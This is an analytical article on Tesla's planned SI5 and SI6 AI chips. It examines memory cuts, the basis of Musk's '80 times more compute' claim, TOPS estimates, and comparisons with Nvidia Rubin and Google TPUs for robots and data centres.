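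Tesla once planned to avoid this conflict with a shared design. In July 2025, Musk said he wanted SI6 and Dojo 3 to be "basically the same chip", with perhaps two in a car or an Optimus and five to twelve on a server board, according to Tom's Hardware. In the November slides, Dojo 3 has stacked HBM and chiplets, so it can no longer be physically the same chip as SI6. The two could still share an instruction set, the basic commands a processor can execute, which would let Tesla use much of the same software on both.

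### SI6.5

In the spring of 2026, Musk revealed SI6.5, an intermediate chip then called AI6.5. It would have the same arrangement of TRIP units and SRAM as SI6 and somewhat higher performance. The main known difference is the manufacturer: Samsung is to make SI6 in Texas and TSMC is to make SI6.5 in Arizona, both with 2 nm processes, Mujtaba reports.

Engineers have to redo a chip's physical layout to move it from Samsung to TSMC, even if the logic stays the same, because each foundry has its own rules for arranging transistors and wires. That gives Tesla a chance to fix problems it has found in SI6 and raise the clock rate. Tesla hasn't disclosed SI6.5's memory capacity or power, and the published accounts of the November slides don't list the chip, so it isn't clear whether Tesla still plans to make it.

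### The October memory cut

The reports of how much memory the chips would have differ mainly because Musk changed the plan twice in two days.

| Date | SI5 | SI6 |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 144 GB | 216 GB |
| Musk, 1 October 2026 | 72 GB | 144 GB |
| Musk, 2 October 2026 | 96 GB | No further change |
| Slides, early November 2026 | 6 times SI4 | 9 times SI4 |

After the second change, both chips had lost exactly a third of their planned memory. 박 still gave 96 and 144 GB on 24 November, and the ratios on the slides match those figures if SI4 has 16 GB. These are the best figures available, but Tesla could change its plans again.

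Musk announced the first cut in reply to a post on X about a forecast by Micron, an American memory maker. Micron's chief financial officer had said on an earnings call that each humanoid robot would need more than 200 GB of DRAM and several terabytes of flash storage, according to IT之家's *马斯克：为推进Optimus机器人量产，特斯拉AI5芯片内存用量砍半* (2026). The user combined this with Musk's prediction that robots will outnumber people. Ten billion robots would need 2 trillion GB of DRAM, which is 44 years of world output at about 45 billion GB a year. Musk answered that Tesla was reducing the memory in both chips to secure enough for Optimus production and to lower costs considerably.

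Cost was a concern. In November Musk wrote that the SI4 computer "costs twice as much now" because of memory and storage prices (24/7 Wall St., *Tesla's AI4 computer now costs twice as much*, 2026). Even after the cut, SI5 has six times as much memory as SI4. The lower capacity lets Tesla equip 50% more SI5 chips from the same memory supply.

Musk said the second change was made because, at 72 GB, Tesla would have been the only company using the lowest-density version of LPDDR5. The photographs show 12 memory packages, so 72 GB works out to 6 GB per package and 96 GB to 8 GB. A part with a single customer can be hard to obtain and may not be cheaper, because the manufacturer has to make it specially.

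Tesla could also cut the capacity of the 12 packages without changing the bandwidth, as Musk said it had. Lower-density packages each hold less, but they can keep the same number of wires and the same wire speed, which together determine the bandwidth.

### Would a robot need more?

Micron's 200 GB estimate is the main evidence against the cut. SI6 has 144 GB and SI5 has 96 GB, both well below that figure. But Micron sells memory, so it gains if customers expect to need more. cnBeta describes the estimate as an industry forecast for the end of the decade, so it doesn't show what Optimus needs. The comparison also depends on how many chips each robot has. Two SI5 chips would have 192 GB, close to Micron's figure, although the total would be less useful if each chip held a copy of the same networks as a backup.

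Arithmetic supports Musk's argument that bandwidth matters more than capacity, at least for the networks that control movement. If SI5 can read 920 GB per second and a network must react 30 times a second, the chip can read at most about 31 GB for each reaction. A network that uses all its parameters every time could therefore fill only about a third of the chip's 96 GB of memory. At 460 GB per second, it could fill only about a sixth.

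But a robot can run several networks. One that plans a task or answers a question can take a second or more, and could make good use of the remaining memory. Some large networks also use only a fraction of their parameters for each output, so they need a lot of memory but comparatively little bandwidth. Musk's argument is weakest for these networks, which may give a general-purpose robot much of its ability.

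AI4.5 shows that Musk's worry about bandwidth is justified. When he cut the chip's memory from 32 GB to 24 GB in November, he argued that it could hardly make full use of 32 GB at its bandwidth anyway, as IT之家's *特斯拉AI4.5芯片有望明年推出，马斯克称内存太贵，从32GB降到24GB* (2026) reports. Tesla had switched the chip to LPDDR5X to save energy, and Musk cancelled it because it then couldn't move data fast enough, according to a report by The Information retold in Faisal's *Tesla Scraps AI4.5 Self-Driving Chip as Memory Squeeze Bites* (2026). SI5 uses the same family of memory. Its 12 memory packages may give it enough bandwidth, but Tesla hasn't published a measurement.

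Robots are still a small part of the memory market. 박 cites a forecast by the research firm Counterpoint that the computers in humanoid robots will need 172,000 terabits of DRAM in 2030, more than 20 times this year's amount. That is about 21.5 million GB, enough for roughly 150,000 robots with 144 GB each, and less than 0.1% of the world's current annual output. Data centres caused the shortage that led Tesla to cut SI5's memory. If the shortage eases, Tesla could probably give SI5 more memory without redesigning the processor, since Musk changed the capacity twice in October, months after Tesla had finished the die.

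## What does "80 times more compute" mean?

The 80 almost certainly comes from multiplying three numbers: 8 for raw computing power, 5 for running Tesla's software more efficiently, and 2 for the step from SI5 to SI6. The 5 isn't an increase in operations per second. By Musk's latest figures, SI6 would do about 20 times as many operations per second as SI4, and would be 80 times faster only on work that SI4 does unusually badly.

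Tesla hasn't published this calculation, but Musk gave all three factors before the slides appeared. The factor of 2 comes from his posts on X, where he said SI6 (then called AI6) would roughly double SI5's performance, as reported in Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Agrees Tesla AI5 Is 'Golden Key' For Company's Physical AI*. He gave the other two factors on a podcast.

### Musk's two accounts of the 40

Musk explained the 40-fold gain of SI5 on the All-In podcast in September 2025, and Tesla Oracle's *Tesla delays FSD v14, AI5 chips to be 40x better than AI4* (2025) transcribes the passage. He said SI5 would have eight times the "nominal raw compute" of SI4, about nine times the memory and five times the memory bandwidth. He then multiplied the 8 by 5 to account for fixing "sub-optimal" things in SI4's silicon. This 5 is unrelated to the fivefold bandwidth. The 8 comes from a denser manufacturing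 process and more execution units, according to 快科技.

Moments earlier in the same answer, he had explained the 40 differently. "To be precise", he said, it was relative to SI4's worst limitation, an operation called softmax. SI4 has to emulate softmax in around 40 steps, and SI5 would do it directly in a few.

The two accounts are not quite consistent. If "a few" means four, SI5 needs a tenth as many steps. Softmax would then speed up 80 times if each step also runs eight times faster, or 10 times if it doesn't, but not 40 times. Musk was speaking off the cuff, so the arithmetic isn't worth examining too closely, but both accounts concern parts of the work that SI4 handles poorly.

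Reports tend to omit the qualification. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk claims Tesla's new AI5 chip is 40x more performant*, written after the October 2025 earnings call, said nobody knew what metric the comparison used, although Musk had described it on the podcast a month before. In April 2026 Tom's Hardware still wrote "up to 40X" and "in certain scenarios", but the accounts of the November slides give 40 and 80 with no such limit.

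### What softmax does

Softmax turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all:

share of score i = e^(score i) / (e^(score 1) + e^(score 2) + … )

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Transformers, the type of neural network behind most recent AI, use such shares in a step called attention. For example, each patch of a camera image takes in information from the other patches in proportion to their shares.

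The main circuits of an AI chip multiply and add, but they can't divide or calculate powers of e. A chip without dedicated circuits for these operations has to approximate the results with a series of simpler steps, which is presumably what Musk means by emulation.

Softmax is a small part of the arithmetic in attention. With lists of 64 numbers, each score takes 64 multiplications to produce and its share takes another 64 to apply, but softmax calculates only one power of e per score. Softmax can still take up much of the running time if the multiplying circuits sit idle while a slower part of the chip works through 40 steps. A figure in TOPS doesn't capture this delay, so Musk has a good reason to talk about something else.

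### Would a whole network run 40 times faster?

Probably not. When a chip speeds up one part of a job more than the rest, the overall gain depends on how much time that part took before. Suppose softmax runs 40 times faster on SI5 and everything else runs 8 times faster. If softmax takes up a fraction f of the running time on SI4, then:

overall gain = 1 / (f/40 + (1 − f)/8)

| Share of SI4's running time spent on softmax | Overall gain with SI5 |
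|---|---|
| 10% | 8.7 times |
| 25% | 10 times |
| 50% | 13.3 times |
| 90% | 28.6 times |

Even a network that spends half its time on softmax would run only about 13 times faster, and a program would have to do nothing but softmax to run 40 times faster. Tesla hasn't disclosed how much of their time its networks spend on softmax.

Memory bandwidth can limit the gain further. A network limited entirely by how fast it reads parameters from main memory speeds up only as much as the bandwidth rises, which is five times by Musk's figures. If SI6 has as many memory wires as SI5 and uses the 50% faster LPDDR6 standard, it would reach about 7.5 times SI4's bandwidth. Using fewer bits per number and the SRAM on the die could raise the speedup above the increase in bandwidth.

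*Tesla's new AI5 chip promises 40x the performance of its predecessor* (Gülen, 2025) lists two improvements besides the one to softmax: direct support for mixed precision, which lets a network use long numbers where accuracy matters and short ones elsewhere, and sparse operations, which skip multiplications by zero. Both can speed up the ordinary multiplications that make up most of a network, so the factor of 5 could apply to more than softmax.

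A chip reaches its peak speed only if all its multipliers are busy all the time. If the factor of 5 came entirely from keeping the multipliers busier, SI4 could be reaching at most 20% of its peak on Tesla's software today, because SI5 can't exceed 100% of its own. If SI5 reached a more realistic 60%, SI4 would be at 12%. That is low for a chip Tesla designed for its own cars, but possible, since SI4 builds on a design from before Tesla's networks relied heavily on transformers. Skipping zeros and using shorter numbers could also supply some of the factor of 5, in which case SI4 could be running closer to its peak.

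Musk's more cautious figure is consistent with the table. On the October 2025 call, he followed the 40-fold figure with "But just to say safely, it's a 10x improvement", according to The Motley Fool's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). He had been using both figures for over a year when he gave the 10-fold one in November 2026, so it wasn't a retreat from 40.

### From 8 to 10, and from 40 to 50

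The estimate for raw compute has risen slightly. Musk said 8 times in September 2025. By January 2026 the figure being cited was 10 times, as in Global China EV's *Tesla "almost done" with AI5 chip design with 10x the computing power* (2026). When Tesla finished the design in April, *Tesla AI5 taped out, Elon Musk shares first look at next-gen chip* (Alvarez, 2026) gave a range of 8 to 10 times.

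The larger figure rose with it. The Driven's *Elon Musk says Tesla AI 5 chip design "almost done"* had 50 times in its headline, and in November Musk projected up to 50 times overall, which is the new factor of 10 multiplied by the old factor of 5. Doubling that for SI6 would give 100, not 80. So the slides seem to use Musk's 2025 factors, even though they were made or updated after 2 October 2026. The difference between 80 and 100 matters little compared with the uncertainty in the factors, but it suggests that nobody measured the 80 on a chip or recalculated it for the slides.

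Nobody could have measured it on SI6, which was still in engineering review in June. Even the 8 and the 5 for SI5 date from before Tesla had a sample. Musk acknowledged this on the October 2025 call, saying of his efficiency claims that "the proof's in the pudding" and that Tesla first had to make the chip.

### Two estimates in TOPS

Tesla hasn't given a speed for SI4, so converting the ratios into operations per second requires an estimate. Tom's Hardware started from HW3, the previous car computer, which is officially rated at 72 TOPS per chip. Musk once said that HW4, now called SI4, was three to eight times as powerful as HW3. That gives 216 to 576 TOPS for SI4, and multiplying by 80 gives 17,280 to 46,080 TOPS for SI6. ServerNews credits this range to Tom's Hardware, not to Tesla.

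The multiplication is correct, but the factor of 5 doesn't belong in a calculation of TOPS, except perhaps for the part that comes from using numbers with fewer bits. A chip that does softmax in four steps instead of 40 finishes sooner because it has fewer operations to do, but its TOPS rating doesn't go up.

Leaving it out and using Musk's latest figure for raw compute gives a second estimate. SI5 would have 10 times SI4's raw compute, and SI6 would have twice SI5's, or 20 times SI4's.

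| | Tom's Hardware's method | Raw compute only |
|---|---|---|
| SI4 | 216–576 TOPS | 216–576 TOPS |
| SI5 | 8,640–23,040 TOPS (40 times) | 2,160–5,760 TOPS (10 times) |
| SI6 | 17,280–46,080 TOPS (80 times) | 4,320–11,520 TOPS (20 times) |

Using Musk's older factor of 8 would lower the right-hand column by a fifth, giving 3,456–9,216 TOPS for SI6. The column would also be too high if part of SI6's doubling comes from the extra SRAM, which keeps the multipliers supplied with data but doesn't add more multipliers.

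Both columns can be checked against one outside figure for SI5, which TeslaMagz and TrendForce put at 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS and Wccftech expected to be close to 2,500. The raw-compute estimate for SI5 overlaps with that range at its lower end. The lowest estimate from Tom's Hardware is about 3.5 times the top of that range. If the reported figure is right and SI6 doubles it, SI6 would have 4,000 to 5,000 TOPS.

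This supports the second estimate, though not very strongly. TeslaMagz doesn't give a source for its number, and the three outlets may all have taken it from the same place. But the number is at least a direct figure for the chip, not another multiple of SI4.

### One chip or two

TeslaMagz describes 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS as roughly five times SI4's raw computing strength, which seems to contradict Musk's figure of 10. TeslaMagz's figure is probably a comparison with the two SI4 chips in a Tesla. In April 2026 Musk said that a single SI5 had five times the computing power of two SI4s, or 10 times that of one, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk reveals Tesla's powerful new AI5 chip*.

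Dividing 2,000 to 2,500 by five gives 400 to 500 TOPS for the two-chip computer, or 200 to 250 for each SI4. The per-chip figure is about three times HW3's 72 TOPS, which is at the bottom of the range Musk gave. If that's right, the upper halves of both columns in the table are too high.

The number of chips also affects how much a new computer would improve a car or robot. Replacing two SI4 chips with one SI5 would provide five times the raw compute, and replacing them with one SI6 would provide 10 times. Wccftech expected both single-chip and dual-chip versions of SI5, so the raw compute of two SI5 computers could differ by a factor of two. If the second chip is a backup that repeats the first one's work, however, two chips get no more done than one.

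Tesla was on the other side of a similar dispute in April 2019, when it compared its two-chip HW3 computer, at 144 TOPS, with a single Nvidia chip. Nvidia objected that the fair comparison was with Nvidia's larger multi-chip computer, at 320 TOPS.

### Number format, peak speed and power

HW3's 72 TOPS rating is for operations on 8-bit whole numbers. If Tesla rated SI6 with 4-bit numbers, the rating would normally be twice as high for the same silicon. Chip makers sometimes double it again by counting the multiplications by zero that a sparse chip skips. So a 20-fold increase in TOPS could be only 10-fold if both chips were rated with the same number format, and fivefold if the skipped multiplications were also excluded.

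A car gets the full benefit of 4-bit numbers only if its whole network stays accurate with them. If parts of the network need 8 or 16 bits, the gain applies to only some of the work, as with softmax.

HW3 also shows how little a peak rating depends on actual performance. Each chip has two accelerators, each with a grid of 96 by 96 multipliers running at 2 GHz. Counting one multiplication and one addition per multiplier per cycle, that is 2 × 96 × 96 × 2 × 2 billion, or about 74 trillion operations a second, close to the official 72 trillion. The calculation doesn't take the network, camera or memory into account. Its great advantage is that anybody can check it, but one chip can run a given program several times faster than another with the same rating.

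The 40-fold gain also depends on power, and nobody has said whether it assumes SI5 at 250 watts or at 800. If it assumes 800, the same chip would run at about two thirds of the speed at 250 watts, because power rises roughly with the cube of clock rate. The 40 would then become about 27 and the 10 about 7, and a robot is more likely to get these lower numbers.

### Why a multiple for Tesla's own software might be better

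TOPS is still not the right measure. A car needs an answer from its network before the next camera frame arrives, and Tesla's engineers need to know how large a network they can run in that time. A comparison on Tesla's own software accounts for softmax, memory delays, number formats and everything else that a peak rating leaves out.

Tesla is also in a better position than most chip designers to make such a comparison. On the October 2025 call, Musk said Nvidia has to satisfy many customers with different requirements, while Tesla's chip team has one customer and can see exactly where its software slows down. If softmax really does slow SI4, fixing it could help a Tesla more than doubling the number of multipliers would.

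Tesla set a good precedent when it introduced HW3 in 2019. It said the new computer processed 2,300 camera frames a second, 21 times the old one's 110. Outsiders couldn't easily repeat the test, but they knew what Tesla had counted and had an absolute number for each computer.

Such a multiple is a weak measure because Tesla picks the software. A network full of softmax makes SI4 look bad, but Tesla's engineers would avoid writing one like that for cars with SI4. The multiple can also change without any change to the chips. If a programmer found a way to emulate softmax on SI4 in 20 steps, SI5's advantage on softmax would halve. A network that doesn't fit in SI4's memory at all can make the advantage arbitrarily large.

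An application-level multiple is more useful than TOPS if it covers a complete network that Tesla runs. Tesla hasn't shown that the 80x figure does, and Musk's explanation ties the figure to SI4's weakest points.

### What would settle it

The most useful thing Tesla could publish is the frame rate of the same version of Full Self-Driving on one SI4 and on one SI6, with the same camera input and equally accurate results. Dividing the SI6 rate by the SI4 rate would give the real multiple for driving. Tesla could run the same comparison for SI5 now, because it has had samples since the spring, and that would test the 40-times figure on which the 80 depends. Musk says the multiple varies by task, and a second pair of frame rates for one of Optimus's networks would show by how much.

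Readers would also need the power each chip drew during the test and the number format each used. If Tesla published the chips' peak TOPS at 8 bits, not counting skipped multiplications, anyone could compare their raw compute without guessing at SI4's. These figures would reveal little about the design, and Tesla published most of the equivalent ones for HW3.

The industry group MLCommons also runs MLPerf, an independent set of benchmarks with fixed networks and minimum accuracy levels, including an automotive version. Tesla's chips might do worse on these benchmarks than on the software they were built for, so a poor score wouldn't refute the 80-times figure. But a good score would be the first evidence of SI5's speed from outside Tesla.

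As it stands, the claim is very hard to disprove. If Tesla released SI6 at 5,000 TOPS, less than a third of the lowest estimate from Tom's Hardware, the company might well be able to say truthfully that some operation ran 80 times faster than on SI4.

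## How would SI6 compare with data-centre accelerators?

A data-centre accelerator is a processor built to train or run neural networks in a server. Nvidia's current one is Rubin. SI6 would probably do between a quarter and two thirds as much arithmetic as a Rubin, and would read its memory at less than a tenth of the speed. That makes it a poor choice for a chatbot with thousands of users, even at a tenth of the price. But a Rubin draws about 2 kilowatts, which is too much for a robot.

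| | SI6 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 4.3–11.5 quadrillion (estimate) | 17.5 quadrillion |
| Memory | 144 GB of LPDDR6 | 288 GB of HBM4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 690–1,380 GB/s (estimate) | 19,200 GB/s |
| Power | Not disclosed (SI5: 250–800 W) | 1,800–2,300 W |
| Availability | Expected 2028–2030 | Shipping |

Nvidia lists Rubin's computing and memory figures on its product page. The SI6 estimates are much less certain. The compute estimate assumes that SI6 has 20 times SI4's raw compute and an 8-bit rating. The bandwidth estimate assumes that SI6 has as many memory wires as SI5 and runs them at LPDDR6's top speed.

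快科技 makes SI6 and Rubin look closer by comparing the Tom's Hardware estimate for SI6, 17 to 46 quadrillion operations per second, with Rubin's 50 PFLOPS (quadrillion floating-point operations per second). Both figures are generous. The SI6 estimate includes Musk's fivefold efficiency gain, which doesn't add operations. Rubin's figure is for 4-bit numbers, and Nvidia labels it "sparse", meaning that it depends on skipping some of the multiplications. Without skipping, Rubin does 35 PFLOPS in the same format.

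Comparing chips by TOPS can also be misleading. Rubin is 70 times faster in 8-bit floating point than in 8-bit whole numbers, the format behind HW3's 72 TOPS. Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet lists only 250 TOPS for Rubin in whole numbers, so a comparison based on TOPS alone would make SI6 look at least 17 times faster than Rubin. Nvidia has cut back the circuits for whole numbers, presumably because its customers prefer floating-point formats.

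The datasheet assumes a power draw of 1,800 watts per Rubin in one type of server, while Tom's Hardware reports an analyst's figure of 2,300 watts. Nvidia's documentation lists a maximum design power of 227 kilowatts for a rack of 72 Rubins, or about 3,150 watts per Rubin, including its share of the rack's other processors and network switches.

Nvidia's target for Rubin's memory bandwidth was 22,000 GB per second. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, wrote in February that memory suppliers were struggling to reach it, and in the autumn Nvidia lowered the official figure to 19,200. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* reported on 2 November that the figure for the eight-chip server had fallen further, to about 16,000 per chip. Since Nvidia missed its target so close to shipping, Tesla's numbers for a chip that is years away need a wide margin of error.

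### Why language models wait for memory

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the chip must finish one token before starting the next. For each token, the chip reads from memory all the parameters the model uses for that token, called the active parameters, and does only one multiplication and one addition with each.

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts this at one to two operations per byte. Rubin can do about 910 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so its arithmetic circuits would be idle almost all the time. For a single user, the ceiling on speed is therefore:

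tokens per second = memory bandwidth / size of the active parameters

A model with 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each takes up 70 GB, all of which a chip must read to write each token. At the press estimate of 768 to 1,536 GB per second, which assumes graphics memory, SI5 could write at most 11 to 22 tokens a second. With LPDDR5X, which fits Musk's description better, the ceiling would be 7 to 13. SI6 would reach 10 to 20 and Rubin 274. Real speeds are lower, because chips don't sustain their peak bandwidth and must also read data about the conversation so far.

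Ten tokens a second is enough for a robot that talks, since people speak at roughly three or four, but it is slow for a model that reasons at length before it acts. SI6 would take at least 100 seconds to write 2,000 tokens of reasoning, and Rubin would take about seven.

Memory bandwidth limits a chip's speed less when it reads a prompt, because it can process all the tokens together and use each parameter many times per read. Its speed then depends more on arithmetic. Bandwidth is also less limiting for models that activate only a small part of their network for each token. For a model with a trillion 4-bit parameters, of which 32 billion are active, the chip reads only 16 GB per token, which would allow 43 to 86 tokens a second at SI6's estimated bandwidth. But the whole model takes up 500 GB, so holding it would take four SI6 chips or two Rubins.

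### Many users at once

A data centre can batch requests from many users, so one read of the parameters serves them all. At first, total output rises almost in proportion to the number of users, and each user's responses slow only slightly.

The gain shrinks because each conversation also has data of its own. For every token so far, the model stores two sets of intermediate results, called keys and values, to avoid calculating them again. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) gives the formula for the size of this cache. For a model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B, with 80 layers and 8 groups of 128 numbers in each, a conversation of 4,096 tokens needs:

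2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 GB

The first 2 is for keys and values, and the last factor is the number of bytes used to store each number. The chip must hold all the caches in memory and read them for every new token, along with the 70 GB of parameters.

| | SI6 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Memory left for caches | 74 GB | 218 GB |
| Conversations that fit | 55 | 162 |
| Tokens per second, one user alone | 10–20 | 274 |
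| Tokens per second for each user, memory full | 5–10 | 67 |
| Total tokens per second, memory full | 260–530 | 10,800 |

Rubin's lead over SI6 in text output grows from 14–28 times with one user to 20–41 times when both chips' memories are full, because Rubin has room for more conversations. With full memories, ten SI6 chips would produce at most half as much text as one Rubin. If each SI6 drew 250 watts, the lowest figure for SI5, the ten would also use more power than the Rubin.

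Even with its memory full, Rubin does only about 1.5 PFLOPS in this example, less than a tenth of its 8-bit peak. Operators can fit in more users by spreading a model over several chips, but that helps with only some of the work. *PAPI* (2025) analysed a 30-billion-parameter model that processed eight tokens per user at a time. Beyond 32 users, arithmetic became the limit for the layers whose parameters all users share. Attention, which reads each user's own cache, was still limited by memory. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) reaches a similar result for a different kind of language model. Without a shared cache, operations per byte level off as users join, and they do so sooner when conversations are long.

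### What Nvidia and Google plan for 2028 to 2030

Nvidia will probably have replaced Rubin before SI6 arrives. Its March 2026 roadmap has Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman, with stacked dies and optical links, in 2028, Tom's Hardware reports. In November Nvidia added Rubin HPC, a 2028 chip for scientific computing, and confirmed cancelling another planned version, Rubin CPX, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA Rubin HPC GPU* (2026). Nvidia has announced nothing for 2029 or 2030. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* considers a "Feynman Ultra" likely, but Nvidia didn't mention one in March.

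These plans could slip. In July SemiAnalysis said that circuit board problems had delayed the new rack for Rubin Ultra to 2028 (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). Nvidia denied this the next day (Mujtaba, 2026, *NVIDIA Quashes Rubin & Kyber Rack Delay Rumors*).

The memory shortage that made Tesla cut SI6 to 144 GB has also affected Nvidia. Nvidia first showed Rubin Ultra with 1 TB, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA updates roadmap, with new details on its next-gen GPU 'Feynman'*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* reported that by August the company was testing versions with as little as 192 GB. If Nvidia ships one of those versions, Rubin Ultra would have a smaller memory-capacity lead over SI6 than Rubin has now.

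Google's position is closer to Tesla's, because it designs its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) together with the networks they run. In 2026 it split the line into TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference, as Vahdat announced in *Our eighth generation TPUs*. TPU 8i has 288 GB of memory and about 8,600 GB per second of bandwidth, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. With the 70 GB model, TPU 8i could generate up to 123 tokens a second, at least six times as many as SI6.

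Tom's Hardware writes that Google apparently chose an older type of HBM to save money. Google therefore also accepts lower performance for lower cost, but it doesn't go as far as Tesla, which uses LPDDR. Google hasn't published a plan for 2028 to 2030 either. The closest thing to one is a hint, reported in Futurum Group's *Google Splits Its TPU Line to Enter the Era of Agentic Silicon*, that it may make more than two TPU models a year.

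### Tesla's case for a narrower chip

Musk responds to such comparisons by saying that Tesla builds its chips for a few networks it already knows. Rubin, for example, supports 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations need and robots don't. Tesla can devote that silicon and power to what its own software uses. Musk wrote on X that SI5 would "punch far above its weight" for this reason, according to EVwire. He added that the chip can do training but Tesla has optimised it mainly for Optimus and its robotaxis.

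The argument is convincing for a robot, but networks can change faster than chips. SI4 was designed for one kind of network and had trouble with softmax when it had to run another. Tesla's competitors are specialising too, with Google's split and Nvidia's separate chip for science.

Musk has also put one SI5 at about the level of Nvidia's Hopper, the 2022 generation that includes the H100, and two at the level of Blackwell, Rubin's predecessor, at much lower cost and power, according to Briefly's *Elon Musk teases expectations for Tesla's AI6 self-driving chip*. This is believable for arithmetic. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion operations per second (TOPS) at 8-bit precision and a Blackwell B200 about 4,500, while the outside figure for SI5 is 2,000 to 2,500. Musk's comparison is evidence against the Tom's Hardware estimate of at least 8,640 TOPS, which would put one SI5 far above an H100.

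The comparison doesn't hold for memory bandwidth. An H100 reads 3,350 GB per second, more than twice the highest estimate for SI5, and a B200 reads about 8,000 GB per second.

SI5's power efficiency depends on which of its power figures applies. At 250 watts it would do 8 to 10 trillion operations per second per watt, about twice as many as a B200. That roughly fits Musk's claim of two to three times Nvidia's performance per watt. But Rubin, Nvidia's current chip, already does 7.6 to 9.7 trillion, so SI5 would have little advantage over it. At 800 watts SI5 would do worse than a B200.

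If SI6 doubles SI5's arithmetic throughput, one SI6 would match a B200's throughput several years after Nvidia began shipping Blackwell. That performance would still be impressive in a robot if Tesla can keep power consumption low enough.

### Computing per wafer

In June 2026 Musk proposed a different measure, writing that SI6 might set a record for "usable intelligence per wafer" after accounting for yield, the share of chips that work. Basenor's *Tesla AI6 Chip Could Set Record for Intelligence Per Wafer* (2026), a blog post by a seller of Tesla accessories, dates the statement to 9 June. Liang, in *Elon Musk aims for record maximum usable compute per wafer*, and IT之家 both report the measure as computing power, which, unlike intelligence, can be measured.

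The measure matters to Tesla because foundries have a limited supply of advanced wafers. If Tesla gets more computing power from each wafer, it can equip more robots.

A rough calculation suggests that SI6 could beat Rubin on throughput per wafer. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 130 half-reticle dies or 60 full-reticle ones. If SI6 takes up half a reticle, like SI5, and does 4,000 to 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a wafer of SI6 dies would do about 520,000 to 650,000 trillion. Rubin does 17,500 trillion with two dies that are each close to a full reticle, so a wafer holds enough dies for about 30 Rubins, which together would do about 525,000 trillion.

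| 8-bit operations per second from one wafer | SI6 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Every die works | 530–660 quadrillion | 525 quadrillion |
| One defect per 10 cm², and any defect ruins a die | 340–430 quadrillion | 220 quadrillion |

The true figure is probably between the rows, because a defect doesn't always make a whole die useless. But a record would have to beat whatever Nvidia is making when SI6 comes out, and Feynman may well do better than Rubin. The measure also leaves out memory, so a chip could hold the record and still spend most of its time waiting for data.

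### Which measure suits which use

| Use | Suitable measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Car or robot | Response time on Tesla's own network at a fixed power | One machine has a deadline to meet and a limited battery |
| Chatbot or similar service | Tokens per second per megawatt, and cost per million tokens, at a set speed per user | Electricity and hardware costs limit how many users a site can serve |
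| Training | Time and number of chips needed to train a given network | Links between chips and memory count as much as peak speed |
| Planning chip production | Computing power from the working chips on a wafer | Wafer supply limits how many chips Tesla can make |

Nvidia already advertises Rubin by the measures for services and training. It reports that its customer CoreWeave, a cloud company, ran the language model DeepSeek-R1 on Rubin in July and measured ten times as many tokens per second per megawatt as on Blackwell. Even these measures can mislead. One chart in Nvidia's datasheet compares Rubin using the sparse 4-bit format with Blackwell using the dense one, which favours Rubin.

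Musk wants to use SI6 in data centres as well as robots, but a good result on Tesla's driving software wouldn't be enough to justify using it in data centres. Tesla hasn't published figures for tokens per megawatt or training time for any SI chip.

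## What does Tesla need these chips for?

Tesla wants SI5 and SI6 mainly for Optimus and for its own data centres. Its cars will keep SI4, which Musk says is enough for them to drive themselves far more safely than a person would. If he is wrong, Tesla will have sold another generation of cars whose computer can't do what buyers expected, as happened with HW3, the computer before SI4, and its predecessors.

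### Where each chip would go

Musk's plans for SI5 have changed repeatedly. In January he still planned to use it in both cars and Optimus. In April he said it would go into Optimus and data centres instead, according to *Tesla announces HW4 Plus with doubled memory* (2026), from the electric vehicle news site Electrek. In a June interview with the investor Ron Baron, he again included cars and said Nvidia's chips would do the training.

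On 22 November, someone on X asked when new cars would get SI5. Musk replied, "It's going to Optimus. Cars will remain at AI4," according to Faisal's *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car* (2026). Tesla's training clusters would get SI5 too. Faisal took this to mean that SI5 would never reach cars. But eleven days later, at the shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk said that SI4's manufacturing process was getting old and that Tesla would gradually move its cars to SI5 in a few years, perhaps followed by SI6 and SI7, according to IT之家's *马斯克：特斯拉AI4芯片潜力还没榨干，AI5先给Optimus人形机器人用* (2026).

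SI6 has a similar order of priority. Musk's January plan gave it to Optimus and data centres. In June IT之家 also listed robotaxis, privately owned cars and data centres in space, and said Optimus and the training clusters would get the chip first and private cars later.

Tesla's production targets help explain why the robot comes first. Musk expects large-scale production of Optimus around the fourth quarter of 2027 and thinks robots could eventually bring in about 80% of Tesla's revenue, 凤凰网科技 reports. Tesla aims to build a million robots a year on its production line in Fremont, California, so even one SI5 per robot would take a million chips annually.

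### What each use demands

| Use | Response time | Power | Memory | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | One result per camera frame, about every 28 milliseconds | Reduces range, especially in slow traffic | Must hold the driving networks and deliver them fast enough for each frame | Tesla pays for a computer in every car |
| Optimus | Milliseconds for balance, a second or more for planning and speech | Comes from a small battery that also runs the motors | Must hold several different networks | Tesla pays for a computer in every robot |
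| Training cluster | No deadline for a single step; the length of the whole run matters | Comes from the grid; supply and cooling set the limit | Several times what the same network needs in a car | Includes links between chips, cooling and electricity |

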